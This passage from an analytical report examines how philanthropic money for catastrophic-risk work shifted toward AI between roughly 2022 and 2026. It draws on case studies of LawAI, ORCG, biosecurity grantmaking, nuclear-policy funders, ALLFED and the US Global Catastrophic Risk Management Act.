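It is unclear how much the appeal raised or how much non-AI work the group still does. ORCG was not trying to move staff from pandemics to AI. If the projects ended, AI would have displaced them only if donors who had supported them, or would have, gave to AI instead. If there were no such donors, the AI grants might have helped the other work survive longer by paying for a director and an office.

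### A separate AI think tank at Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities is a research organization in the effective altruism movement whose work extends well beyond catastrophic risk to areas such as animal welfare. In November 2022, *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (kierangreig, 2022) reported that the organization would spend about $7.5 million that year. The organization had hired 32 people during the year, bringing its permanent staff to 58, and about a third of its roughly 60 research projects were consultancy work. By early 2024 it had started an AI policy think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

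For an organization of that size, creating a separate body has advantages over moving everyone to AI work. The new body can recruit people who know Washington, take positions on bills and raise money from donors who care only about AI, while researchers on other subjects continue under the old name. If the AI forecasts prove wrong, the parent still has its other teams and its reputation for general research, whereas LawAI has neither to fall back on.

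The effect on other work depends on where the new body gets its people and money. If it hires outsiders with new AI grants, nothing else has to shrink. If it takes the parent's best managers, other teams may suffer even though their budgets stay the same. If it consists mainly of an AI team the parent already had, much of the apparent growth is an existing team under a new name.

Separate bodies also make the accounts harder to interpret. Suppose an organization moves its ten AI researchers into an independent think tank, which then grows to 20. Someone who read only the parent's annual reports would conclude that it had abandoned AI, even though the number of people working on AI across the two bodies had doubled.

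### Hiring AI staff around existing teams

An organization can also hire AI specialists without moving its other staff. Suppose a think tank has ten staff, three of them working on AI, and hires six more AI specialists. AI's share of the staff rises from 30% to 56%, but the seven people who work on other subjects keep their jobs. This is reweighting without displacement, and it is easier on existing staff than the other ways a general advocacy group can respond to a surge in AI funding.

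At the start of 2023, the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff. If it could raise the money, it hoped to add one to three more that year, ideally including a senior researcher in American law to work on AI. Three new AI specialists would have made up 31% of the enlarged staff. The organization was also moving its existing researchers to AI, so new hires would have added to a shift already under way.

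Total headcount is not enough to distinguish these cases. The imaginary think tank would also have grown from 10 to 16 people if it had hired nine AI specialists and lost three biosecurity staff.

### What people in the field reported

Around the end of February 2024, one observer held more than 25 one-to-one conversations at two meetings on catastrophic risk, mostly with senior managers and researchers. The observer reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some were newcomers drawn by its new prominence, and others had moved from different work, as Rethink Priorities' think tank had. Several community-building efforts had also started talking about AI safety directly, because it attracted more people than effective altruism did.

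In the discussion that followed, the observer guessed that more than 60% of the effective altruism movement's resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI or its consequences. Even people working on biological risk were paying a lot of attention to how AI might affect that risk. Nuclear security was getting almost nothing from the movement.

These impressions came from people well placed to notice a change, but they are not a survey. The interviewees were anonymous, and people who attend such meetings are probably more interested in AI than a typical civil-protection official or arms-control expert. A reader complained that all but three of the points in the summary were about AI. The observer replied that most of the resources and recent changes were in AI, but acknowledged a special interest in the subject and said that ideally more people in biosecurity would be heard from. The 60% figure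 was a guess about one movement, and there was no earlier estimate to compare it with, so it does not show a trend.

A later forum commenter was asked how far funding for catastrophic risks other than AI had fallen. The commenter was "not sure exactly" but said that ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and the think tank GCRI had been forced to shrink. According to the commenter, ORCG, LawAI, the policy groups Good Ancestors and Global Shield, and the EA Hotel, which houses people working on effective altruist projects, had been forced to move almost entirely to AI work. The commenter added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund now focused almost entirely on AI.

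The commenter admitted to bias from an association with ALLFED, which competes for the same money. This is a reason to check the list but not to dismiss it, since people who raise money for food resilience will notice early when donors leave. The claim about the Survival and Flourishing Fund was roughly right, given the tally that put about 86% of its 2025 recommendations in AI. But the commenter gave no figures for any of the organizations and treated all the moves to AI as forced.

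### Checking a claim of conversion

A new name or mission statement is weak evidence of conversion, since an organization's work can change or stay the same whether or not it changes either. Staff time by subject is better evidence. Publications by subject are easier for outsiders to count, but they lag behind decisions by a year or more, and a simple count gives an infographic the same weight as a book. Income that donors have restricted to AI helps show whether an organization chose to convert or had little choice.

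LawAI easily meets the first two tests. It had biosecurity and future-generations researchers in 2022, and all three of its research teams worked on AI in 2025. Only three of the 14 academic papers that the Legal Priorities Project listed in its 2022 report were mainly about AI. In 2025, LawAI worked only on AI and released more than 30 publications.

The evidence on LawAI's restricted income is less clear. According to Intellispect, $385,000 of LawAI's $728,000 in net assets at the end of 2022 carried donor restrictions. American charities use that category both for money reserved for a particular purpose and for money they must keep until a later date, so the $385,000 may or may not include AI grants. The general-support grant of June 2023 suggests that the group had some freedom to choose its subjects. A list of the restrictions on the 2024 gifts would help show whether it could still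 return to other subjects.

ORCG had not converted by the end of 2024. Its review of that year lists 17 reports, papers, briefs and research notes, a few of them not yet published. Nine were about AI, five about pandemics and biosecurity, two about food supply and one about risk management, so nearly half the output was still about subjects other than AI. The count may understate the work on risk management, because that one item was a new edition of a long report and the review does not show how staff divided their time.

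This mix was unlikely to last because ORCG had at least $322,510 from Open Philanthropy restricted to AI work and no secure funding for its other subjects. The commenter's description of ORCG as almost wholly an AI group is plausible but unconfirmed. Publications from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the other subjects disappeared, and a breakdown of ORCG's income would show whether any donor had answered the appeal.

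The comment's claim that these groups "had to" pivot fits ORCG much better than LawAI. ORCG publicly asked for money to avoid becoming an AI organization, while LawAI's leaders said they wanted to become one and announced it in a year when the organization's income was falling. With unrestricted money today, ORCG might run a biosecurity workshop in Mexico, and LawAI would probably do more work on AI law.

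## What happened to biosecurity and nuclear weapons work

ORCG found it hard to raise money for anything except AI, but biosecurity funding as a whole grew quickly, and donors increasingly cited AI as a reason for their grants. Nuclear weapons policy lost much of its funding, but its largest funder had decided to leave before the AI boom, and other donors began to replace some of the money in 2025.

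### How AI made biosecurity easier to fund

AI changes the risk of biological attack by helping both attackers and defenders. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. A good AI system could supply some of the knowledge, or help design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Defenders can use similar systems to develop vaccines, find suspicious orders for genetic material or notice an unusual outbreak early. Nobody knows which side will gain more, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a new vaccine still has to pass trials and reach millions of people.

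Coefficient Giving mentioned two further dangers when it announced a call for biosecurity proposals in spring 2026. Capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to cause harm, and well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, which could happen even without AI. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognize them.

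The link to AI made biosecurity easier to fund because donors who ranked AI first could now support biosecurity without changing their ranking. It also gave donors a reason to act soon, because if AI will soon make attacks easier, masks and screening laws are more useful this year than in ten years. Coefficient Giving called the problems increasingly urgent and said its team was looking to "spend more and spend faster".

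Concern about AI probably does not explain all the growth in the foundation's biosecurity grants. Mirror bacteria were a separate concern, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund had left pandemic projects without a major donor.

### What Coefficient Giving offered to pay for

Coefficient Giving opened its biosecurity call by predicting rapid progress in AI and biotechnology, and warned of "mirror bacteria or viruses engineered with AI tools". An applicant might reasonably have concluded that every proposal needed a link to AI. Applicants had until 11 May 2026 to describe a project in no more than 500 words. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year, and had passed that figure by about September.

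The foundation's examples of projects it might fund were more varied. It gave 28 of them in four categories, and eight mentioned AI.

| Category | Examples | Examples that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing transmission, such as masks and air filters | 6 | 0 |
| Technical safeguards and governance | 7 | 7 |
| Policy and advocacy | 10 | 1 |
| Recruiting and training people | 5 | 0 |

All but one of the AI examples were technical, such as testing whether AI models can help experts make new pathogens, paying a group to try to bypass AI companies' safeguards, and measuring how quickly freely available models are catching up. The policy examples would have looked familiar in 2021. Coefficient Giving suggested campaigns for government stockpiles of reusable respirators, for portable air cleaners, and for laws on DNA screening. Three of the ten policy examples concerned mirror life. All 28 examples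 were hypothetical, so they do not show how the foundation divided its money.

The call was narrower than general pandemic preparedness because it was about preventing and surviving engineered threats. Respirators and air cleaners would also help in a natural pandemic, but planning hospital beds for a bad influenza season would fit the call less easily.

Coefficient Giving also said it was "much less likely to fund" proposals in some areas, including rapid diagnostic tests, adaptable medicines, ultraviolet disinfection, defences against threats to farming, and methods of detecting a pathogen without knowing in advance what to look for. But its policy examples included advocacy for government funding of this kind of detection, so a policy group could more easily ask for a grant to campaign for detection systems than a laboratory could ask for one to build them.

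Detection research had at least one other possible source of money. Blueprint Biosecurity, a specialist non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports, issued its own call for proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, which covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. A specialist can keep a subject going after a large donor has given it a lower priority, but less reliably when the specialist depends on the same donor.

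### Biosecurity policy that does not need AI

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. General advocates wanted governments to require these checks well before ChatGPT was released; *Future Proof*, for example, called for such a rule. Specialists have since built the tools. One group, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched free screening software that companies anywhere can use, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*.

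Britain published voluntary screening guidance for sellers and users of synthetic DNA. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025), which covers June 2023 to June 2025, credits the recommendation to a government advisory panel with members from industry, universities and think tanks. Ministers kept the option of giving the guidance legal force. In 2026, Coefficient Giving was still offering to fund advocacy for enforceable screening rules in the United States and the European Union.

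The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former politicians and senior officials, has argued since 2015 for stronger central leadership of US biological defences. Its main proposals were already years old when AI became a political issue.

The British strategy also originated elsewhere. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which still has a biosecurity team, had published proposals on the subject nine months before the strategy appeared. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the progress report, linked the strategy to the lessons of Covid-19. The government did not credit any outside campaign group, so it is hard to say how much the Centre or anyone else contributed.

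Most of what the UK Government reported had little to do with AI. Officials had built a first version of a "Biothreats Radar", which brings together information on threats to human, animal and plant health. Ten laboratories had formed a network to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. A project that identifies respiratory infections within hours was running in 10 hospital trusts, and the government planned to extend it to as many as 30. The government also planned its largest pandemic exercise ever for autumn 2025, the first at that level since 2016.

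This programme included AI. The government had set up a permanent team to test how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. The advisory panel had helped the science department choose five priorities, one of which was combining engineering biology with technologies such as AI and automation.

Governments tend to emphasize successes when they report on their own progress, and some of the achievements the UK Government listed were pilots or plans. But it intended to invest over £1 billion in a network of biosecurity centres, including rebuilding an animal health laboratory at Weybridge. That is more than ten times the $100 million that Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026, though the government would spend it over many years. Philanthropists have much more influence over which groups advise governments on biosecurity than over how much biosecurity a country has.

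### The nuclear field's earlier loss

The nuclear field had already shrunk before 2023 because its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, had decided to leave, so the move to AI does not explain the whole decline. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the foundation gave roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. After a review in late 2020, it closed the programme earlier than planned, with about $30 million for a final three-year phase. On Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page, Longview estimates that the decision halved the field's funding.

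MacArthur's nuclear programme ended in 2024, when grants for AI safety were already growing, so the funding shortage for nuclear experts was at its worst while AI groups were hiring. This timing alone does not show that AI caused the shortage.

Later funding may not repair all the damage. The MacArthur Foundation's last phase of funding included support for ten organizations it considered essential to the nuclear policy field. Nearly half found some replacement funding, but most of the ten still worried about whether they could continue as before. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These departures began before anyone at 80,000 Hours proposed to stop writing about nuclear policy.

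The closure also brought in a new kind of donor, Longview Philanthropy, which began considering nuclear grants in December 2021. Longview reasoned that the loss of funding had probably left many exceptional people without support, and that this was a good time to focus the field on its most important goals.

### A consortium of nuclear funders

In 2025 several donors formed the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers to back projects too large for any one of them. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens as the founding members. Carnegie, a large American foundation with a long history in this field, runs the consortium, and Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* counts Carnegie as a founder too. Longview put the consortium's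 initial size at $10 million.

The first open call drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the consortium chose 12, worth $5.44 million in total. Promising proposals had asked for more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of the work it found promising.

The table sorts the 12 grants by their titles.

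| Main subject | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crises, deterrence and escalation | 4 | $2.09 million |
| Nuclear weapons and outer space | 3 | $1.36 million |
| China | 3 | $1.05 million |
| Modelling nuclear war and ways to reduce the danger | 2 | $0.94 million |

None of the project titles mentions AI. The closest is a University of Pennsylvania project on competition between the United States and China, which covers emerging technologies. Other projects may include some AI work, but their applicants evidently did not need to mention it in the title to get funded. A quarter of the money went to space projects, including a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of whether inspectors could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

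The recipients are think tanks, universities, mediators and verification experts, and do not include the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GCRI or ORCG. But Carnegie Corporation of New York lists Longview, which also funds a great deal of AI safety work, as a supporter of ten of the 12 projects. General catastrophic-risk donors are therefore helping to sustain nuclear policy work by paying specialists.

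The consortium announced a second call in April 2026, with grants of $50,000 to $1 million and decisions due in late autumn or winter. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists AI, along with space and cyber systems, among the technologies that might make a crisis more dangerous. The consortium asked applicants to name the people they would influence and explain how that would reduce nuclear risk. It did not normally prioritise public awareness or general advocacy campaigns without a clear route to decision-makers. These criteria favour an expert with contacts in a defence ministry over a group seeking to build public support for disarmament.

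Other nuclear funders do pay for campaigning. Ploughshares' *Our Grantees* lists support for the Arms Control Association's public education, its work with Congress, and its staff time on a joint effort to stop the nuclear arms race.

Carnegie has also continued to make nuclear grants under its own name. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced awards to seven organizations that study how developments in space, AI and cyber technology affect nuclear risk. In January 2026, the foundation announced another $8.2 million for 20 organizations. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes projects ranging from a training programme for young nuclear security professionals to workshops that help journalists cover the subject. Carnegie announced this round on the same day as the consortium's grants, and some of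 the money may appear in both totals.

### Longview's nuclear fund

Longview Philanthropy kept its nuclear weapons fund when it closed its public fund. The nuclear fund supports research that officials can use when a political opportunity arises, training for technical experts who might enter government, and informal talks between rival powers. Longview gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear weapons. It also pays for research on arms control now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. It will consider proposals on the consequences of nuclear use and on helping civilization survive them.

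Carl Robichaud, one of the two managers, led Carnegie's grantmaking on nuclear security for more than a decade. The other, Matthew Gentzel, has worked on emerging technology at the US Department of Defense and was a policy researcher with OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has no nuclear programme, but when it was still called Open Philanthropy it supported this work indirectly by recommending $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking.

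Longview Philanthropy expected to start 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, so it has treated nuclear policy as more than a minor addition to its AI work. The size of its nuclear fund is harder to judge, because Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors so that it can support risky or confidential projects. This is understandable for secret talks between nuclear powers, but it leaves small donors with little information.

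The evaluation that Giving What We Can aims to finish in December 2026 would help them. For now, the organization lists the fund on its donation platform without recommending it. The fund would have qualified for a recommendation under an older rule because Longview manages it, but Giving What We Can now recommends only funds whose grantmakers it has examined.

### Founders Pledge and unofficial diplomacy

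Rival governments sometimes stop talking about nuclear weapons when they most need to. Unofficial talks, known as Track 2 dialogues, bring together retired officials, military veterans and other experts. These participants can discuss ideas without committing their governments and then report back. In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials also take part, usually in a private capacity.

Founders Pledge has specialised in supporting these talks. In September 2023 it advised donors to give the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, $200,000 for talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts. According to Founders Pledge, these were the only Track 2 talks between the two countries on strategic nuclear issues, and the grant allowed the participants to meet in person for the first time in five years. In January 2024 it also recommended $2.5 million for the Carnegie Endowment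 for International Peace to start a project called "Averting Armageddon", according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page. The endowment is a think tank, separate from the Carnegie foundation that runs the consortium.

The fund's own grants are smaller. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten worth about $1.68 million, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
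|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | $690,000 | 41% |
| AI | 4 | $540,000 | 32% |
| AI combined with biosecurity or arms control | 3 | $450,000 | 27% |
| Biosecurity without AI | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Nuclear weapons work got the largest share. A $250,000 grant helped start a dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts. The largest nuclear grant, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war after it has begun. Founders Pledge had looked for a project on this because most other work focuses on preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, developed the proposal with its staff. The project also covers the possible effects of AI agents.

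AI and biosecurity are harder to separate, because one of the grants in the AI row funds talks that include biological risks. But every 2025 grant that touched on biosecurity also concerned AI. In earlier years the fund had supported advocacy for protective equipment in national stockpiles, work that need not involve AI.

The fund was not short of money that year. It took in about $8.3 million and still had $7.5 million in early December. Founders Pledge said it had received much of the money late in the year and would spend most of it over the following quarters.

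It is hard to show that a dialogue between experts made war less likely, and participants may have good reasons to keep any success secret. Most of the evidence for the value of these dialogues comes from Founders Pledge and the people it funds.

### A nuclear group studies AI

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is an example of a specialist organization that took on AI work without leaving its original field. Scientists founded it in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, and it still works to reduce the number and spread of nuclear weapons. In September 2024 it received $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter. Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biotechnology, autonomous weapons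 and cyber security.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists six memos, issued between June 2025 and March 2026, on its *AI & Global Risk Gala* page. Two were about nuclear weapons, including one on the systems leaders use to command them. The others covered biological risks, cyber risks, military uses of AI and artificial general intelligence. FAS brought officials, companies, academics and campaigners together to discuss each subject, then published what it had learned.

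The project ended on 20 May 2026 with a final report and an evening event in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). The federation's *Converging Risks* mainly argues that the danger from AI comes from how it interacts with other technologies and the people who use them, and so does not belong to any single field. The report analyses each risk in terms of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. For example, AI might help an attacker forge a warning of incoming missiles (a threat), the warning system might rely on unchecked data (a vulnerability), and the result could be a mistaken nuclear launch (a consequence).

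This is a clear example of AI-intersection work, since the donor cared mainly about AI and the recipient knew about nuclear weapons. A staff member who began in nuclear non-proliferation wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that they had always associated "existential risks" first with nuclear weapons, but came to see AI as a "force multiplier" across many risks.

The grant brought FAS new money for a new subject, so it probably displaced little existing work, though it may have taken up time that staff would otherwise have spent studying arsenals or treaties. The final event attracted more than 200 leaders and honoured two senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, for their work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the project reached people in power, but it does not show that they changed any nuclear policy.

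The label "AI-intersection work" covers projects that depend on AI to very different degrees. One way to tell them apart is to ask how much value a project would keep if AI suddenly stopped improving. A programme to keep new AI models from helping bioterrorists would lose much of its purpose, while a stockpile of respirators would keep most of its value because pandemics would still occur. An applicant can truthfully present both as a response to AI, but that description gives a donor much information only about the first.

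### What the connection with AI adds

Nuclear-risk groups have substantive reasons to study AI, beyond its appeal to funders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. AI can still make war more likely by encouraging an arms race, contributing to miscalculation and speeding up events until leaders have too little time to think. Arms-control experts already understand how these pressures build in a crisis, but many know little about current AI. For that reason, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to add advanced AI to its training.

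Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 warned about the "AI-nuke nexus" and urged governments to halt the arms races in both technologies. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that they feared people would lose control over decisions about humanity's survival. Disarmament campaigners have made similar appeals about nuclear weapons for decades, and AI gave journalists and politicians a new reason to listen to them.

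Concern about AI also attracts donors to funds that spend much of their money on other risks. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* quotes a supporter, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, who chose the fund because of advanced AI and growing tension between countries. The programme received $10.8 million in 2025, and giving to it grew by 277% that year. Since 41% of the fund's 2025 grants went to work on nuclear weapons, including talks about missiles, some people who gave because of AI probably helped pay for that work.

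### What the connection leaves out

The clearest loss was in Longview Philanthropy's public fund. In 2024 the fund still paid for work on non-nuclear deterrence, but its six grants in 2025 went to AI governance, research on AI's abilities and effects, and related subjects. The fund still touched on pathogens and nuclear weapons, but only through AI, with grants for work on how AI could help people misuse biology and for talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control.

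Small donors who chose Longview's public fund because it covered several risks mostly paid for AI work. The fund's grants do not prove that Longview had lost interest in nuclear weapons, since it had a separate nuclear fund. The Transformative AI Fund later formally required biosecurity and nuclear grants to have a connection with AI.

Some other grants show the same pattern. In June 2026 Founders Pledge gave $500,000 in two grants to help the European Union's AI Office test whether AI models manipulate people. The next month it gave $295,960 to support networks that coordinate about 130 organizations. Two of the networks are for AI policy, one is for "global biosecurity", and the American biosecurity network is for "AI-biosecurity". That label may leave American groups that work on hospital infections or livestock disease unsure whether the network is for them.

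Specialist organizations still work on subjects without an AI connection. One is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI (2026) describes a new tool that helps governments compare 35 nuclear reactor designs by cost, safety, security and other criteria. The organization also planned a campaign in 2026 against reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which separates out plutonium that a country could use in weapons.

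NTI also does a lot of work on AI. Its *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* presents a study that recommends a national commission on innovation in nuclear security, and the group regularly publishes reviews of AI and biology. A specialist with several sources of income can do both kinds of work, but a small general advocate that loses its only biosecurity grant may have to choose whichever kind donors want.

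### Two fields with different weaknesses

Philanthropic funding for biosecurity has grown a great deal, and much of the recent growth came from one donor. Coefficient Giving's $100 million for 2026 was about 18 times the nuclear consortium's first round. If the foundation decided that AI companies had solved the problem of biological misuse, or that another risk was more urgent, no donor of similar size would be ready to replace it. Biosecurity groups could then face a funding shortage like the one nuclear groups faced when MacArthur left.

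Nuclear policy has several donors but much less money. The case for funding it also depends less on AI, as the titles of the consortium's first grants show. If concern about AI fell, nuclear policy would lose some grants for research on new technology, but the end of New START would still give donors reason to support arms control.

The increase in biosecurity grants does not show how much policy work grew, because Coefficient Giving also paid for equipment, laboratory research and training. The new nuclear weapons consortium mostly funds policy research and dialogue, but its total funding is still small compared with the proposals it receives. AI did not clearly displace either field as a whole, since MacArthur had already left nuclear funding and biosecurity grants grew alongside AI grants.

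Specialists do most of the policy work on both biosecurity and nuclear weapons. General advocates play a larger part in biosecurity, partly because Britain's advisory system is open to think tanks and partly because the subject was always near the centre of their programmes. In nuclear policy, their influence now comes mainly through donors such as Longview and Founders Pledge, which compare nuclear war with other catastrophes and then hire or fund career nuclear specialists.

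## What happened to food security and all-hazards resilience work

Biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy have experts in ministries, universities and old foundations who will keep working regardless of what effective altruist donors decide. Very few people have that kind of backing to study how humanity would survive a catastrophe. People in this field plan how to feed populations after a nuclear winter, a large volcanic eruption or a collapse of power and transport. They also press governments to assess and plan for extreme events of every kind.

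### Feeding people when harvests fail

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, models how much food would be left after a disaster and looks for ways to make up the shortfall. *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* describes its median scenario for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia, in which smoke blocks enough sunlight to cut crop yields by about 35%. The war also disrupts between a third and a half of the world's industry, and shortages of supplies such as fertilizer reduce yields by about 20%. If the two losses multiply, harvests fall by 48%. Trade would also break down, so countries that import much of their food would be worse off than average.

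Governments could respond by giving people the crops that now feed animals or become biofuel. Farmers could plant more land and move cold-tolerant crops to places where they would still grow. ALLFED's simulations suggest that relocating crops could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Seaweed, greenhouses and factories that make food from gas or crop waste could add more food.

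A pandemic or cyberattack that shut down industry would cut off fuel, fertilizer and running water, but it would not block sunlight. ALLFED has shown that people could then turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove, and it is studying how to generate electricity from cars that run on gas made from wood.

No obvious group campaigns for this work. Patients and drug companies lobby for research on diseases, and retired officials and foundations have supported arms control for decades. Nobody alive has been through a nuclear winter, and no industry expects to make money from preparing for one. ALLFED says its projects are also too specialized and cross-cutting for donors who divide their money between AI, biosecurity and climate. To gain a commercial ally, it proposed a project costing $80,000 to $120,000 that would try to persuade makers of fluorescent bulbs to campaign for indoor air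 standards requiring ultraviolet lamps. Such standards would leave a much larger stock of bulbs to use in an extreme pandemic.

Applicants can get public money for ordinary food security work without mentioning AI. fundsforNGOs' *Call for Nordic and Baltic Solutions for Strengthening Food Security and Resilience* (2026) describes a programme for about ten projects on crisis preparedness, infrastructure and regionally produced food. These projects would help in a blockade or after a bad summer, but less in a nuclear winter, because farms that far north would be among the first to fail.

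### ALLFED loses its main donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supplied most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would get far less than it expected because the fund was shifting towards AI safety. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, asked for $800,000 over the year and warned that ALLFED would otherwise have to halve its budget and make large staff cuts in June. The $800,000 was less than 0.25% of what Open Philanthropy gave for AI in 2025.

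Several readers asked why Open Philanthropy was not funding ALLFED. ALLFED replied that the foundation had never given it a grant. Different teams there had discussed the appeal and concluded that it didn't fit, without giving a direct reason. Open Philanthropy's growing AI budget therefore took no funding away from ALLFED.

Readers of ALLFED's earlier appeal reported giving $100, NZ$1,000 and about $6,000. Its next appeal, in November 2025, doesn't give the total raised by the earlier one, but the money was clearly too little to prevent the cuts. ALLFED reduced its team in June, and by November it had halved its staff and programmes and put several food projects on hold. It needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core team and most important projects going for a year. A few donors offered to match gifts up to $20,000, or 5% of that amount.

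If ALLFED's explanation is right, this is displacement. ALLFED had an interest in making donors feel responsible, but its account fits the tally of the fund's 2025 recommendations. Besides AI, global health also competed for donors' money. The November appeal mentions donors who were busy filling the gap left by the US aid agency, USAID.

ALLFED halved its team in 2025 but still released 16 research papers that year, after submitting 16 academic papers in 2024. Some of these may be the same papers, since research can take a year or more to appear. A fall in output would show up later, and a list of publications doesn't include projects on hold.

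### Whether food resilience deserves more money

Denkenberger wrote that AI safety should get more money in total, but that at recent funding levels the next dollar would do about as much good in resilience. The logarithmic rule from the earlier worked example gives a rough check. If donors spend $400 million a year on AI safety and $2 million on food resilience, the next dollar does equal good in both when the risk that food plans address, multiplied by its tractability, is 1/200 of the figure for AI. Using Toby Ord's estimate of AI risk and assuming equal tractability, the risk that food plans address would have to be 1 in 2,000, half his estimate for nuclear war.

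Denkenberger's claim is reasonable on those numbers, but they overstate his case. Food plans could remove only part of the risk from nuclear war, and the $2 million excludes what governments already spend on farming research and grain reserves. However, Ord's figure excludes famines that civilization survives, where food plans would do most of their good.

Outside estimates of the value of this work vary enormously. The November appeal cites the research group CEARCH, which rated policy advocacy on nuclear and volcanic winters at around 30 times the cost-effectiveness of a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of mostly global health charities. The analyst Vasco Grilo guessed that its cost-effectiveness was within the same order of magnitude as that of GiveWell's top charities. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities studied a project to demonstrate rapid food production and estimated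 that cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points this way would cost about $260 million, with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. ALLFED quotes Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with its own estimates but thought the case for having an organization in the area was relatively solid.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The forum commenter who said that ALLFED had been forced to shrink said the same of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI's current size and how it divides its time are unclear. It is a poor example of AI work displacing resilience work, because it had already turned mostly to AI by 2021 and any later cuts probably fell on AI research too. Its experience suggests that moving to AI early did not guarantee a general institute a share of later AI funding.

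### What Congress asked for in 2022

Only a government can ration food or run a stockpile for a whole country, so a law that forces officials to plan could achieve more than any grant to a charity. The American attempt at such a law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, began as a bill by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. Kaushik (2022), in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, argued for it by comparing the $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic.

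The bill first introduced in the U.S. Congress required the President to submit the assessment, with help from a committee co-chaired by one of his senior representatives. The final Act gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). This moved the work one level down from the centre of government, where general advocates usually wanted it.

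The U.S. Code required a report to Congress by 23 December 2023 and another every ten years. The report had to include an estimate of the total risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, a separate analysis of the worst threats, and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall in the next ten years.

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, to add an annex to its operational plans explaining how it would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, the plan must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA then had to test the plan in an exercise within a year, and the department had to report the results to Congress a year after that.

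This was close to what resilience advocates wanted, but it had weaknesses. Congress set no deadline for the annex, and the deadline for the exercise depends on the annex, so officials could delay both indefinitely. The Act gave the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. It named officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies to consult, including NASA and the Treasury, but left out the Department of Agriculture. Its list of sectors that a catastrophe might disrupt also omits food, although planners could include it under "basic needs".

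### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The department hired a research centre that RAND runs for it, and the centre produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). A November 2024 commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, called the report well done and said it had been released about two weeks earlier, some ten months after the legal deadline.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Suggested response and recovery measures |
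|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Evacuations, coordinated planetary defence |
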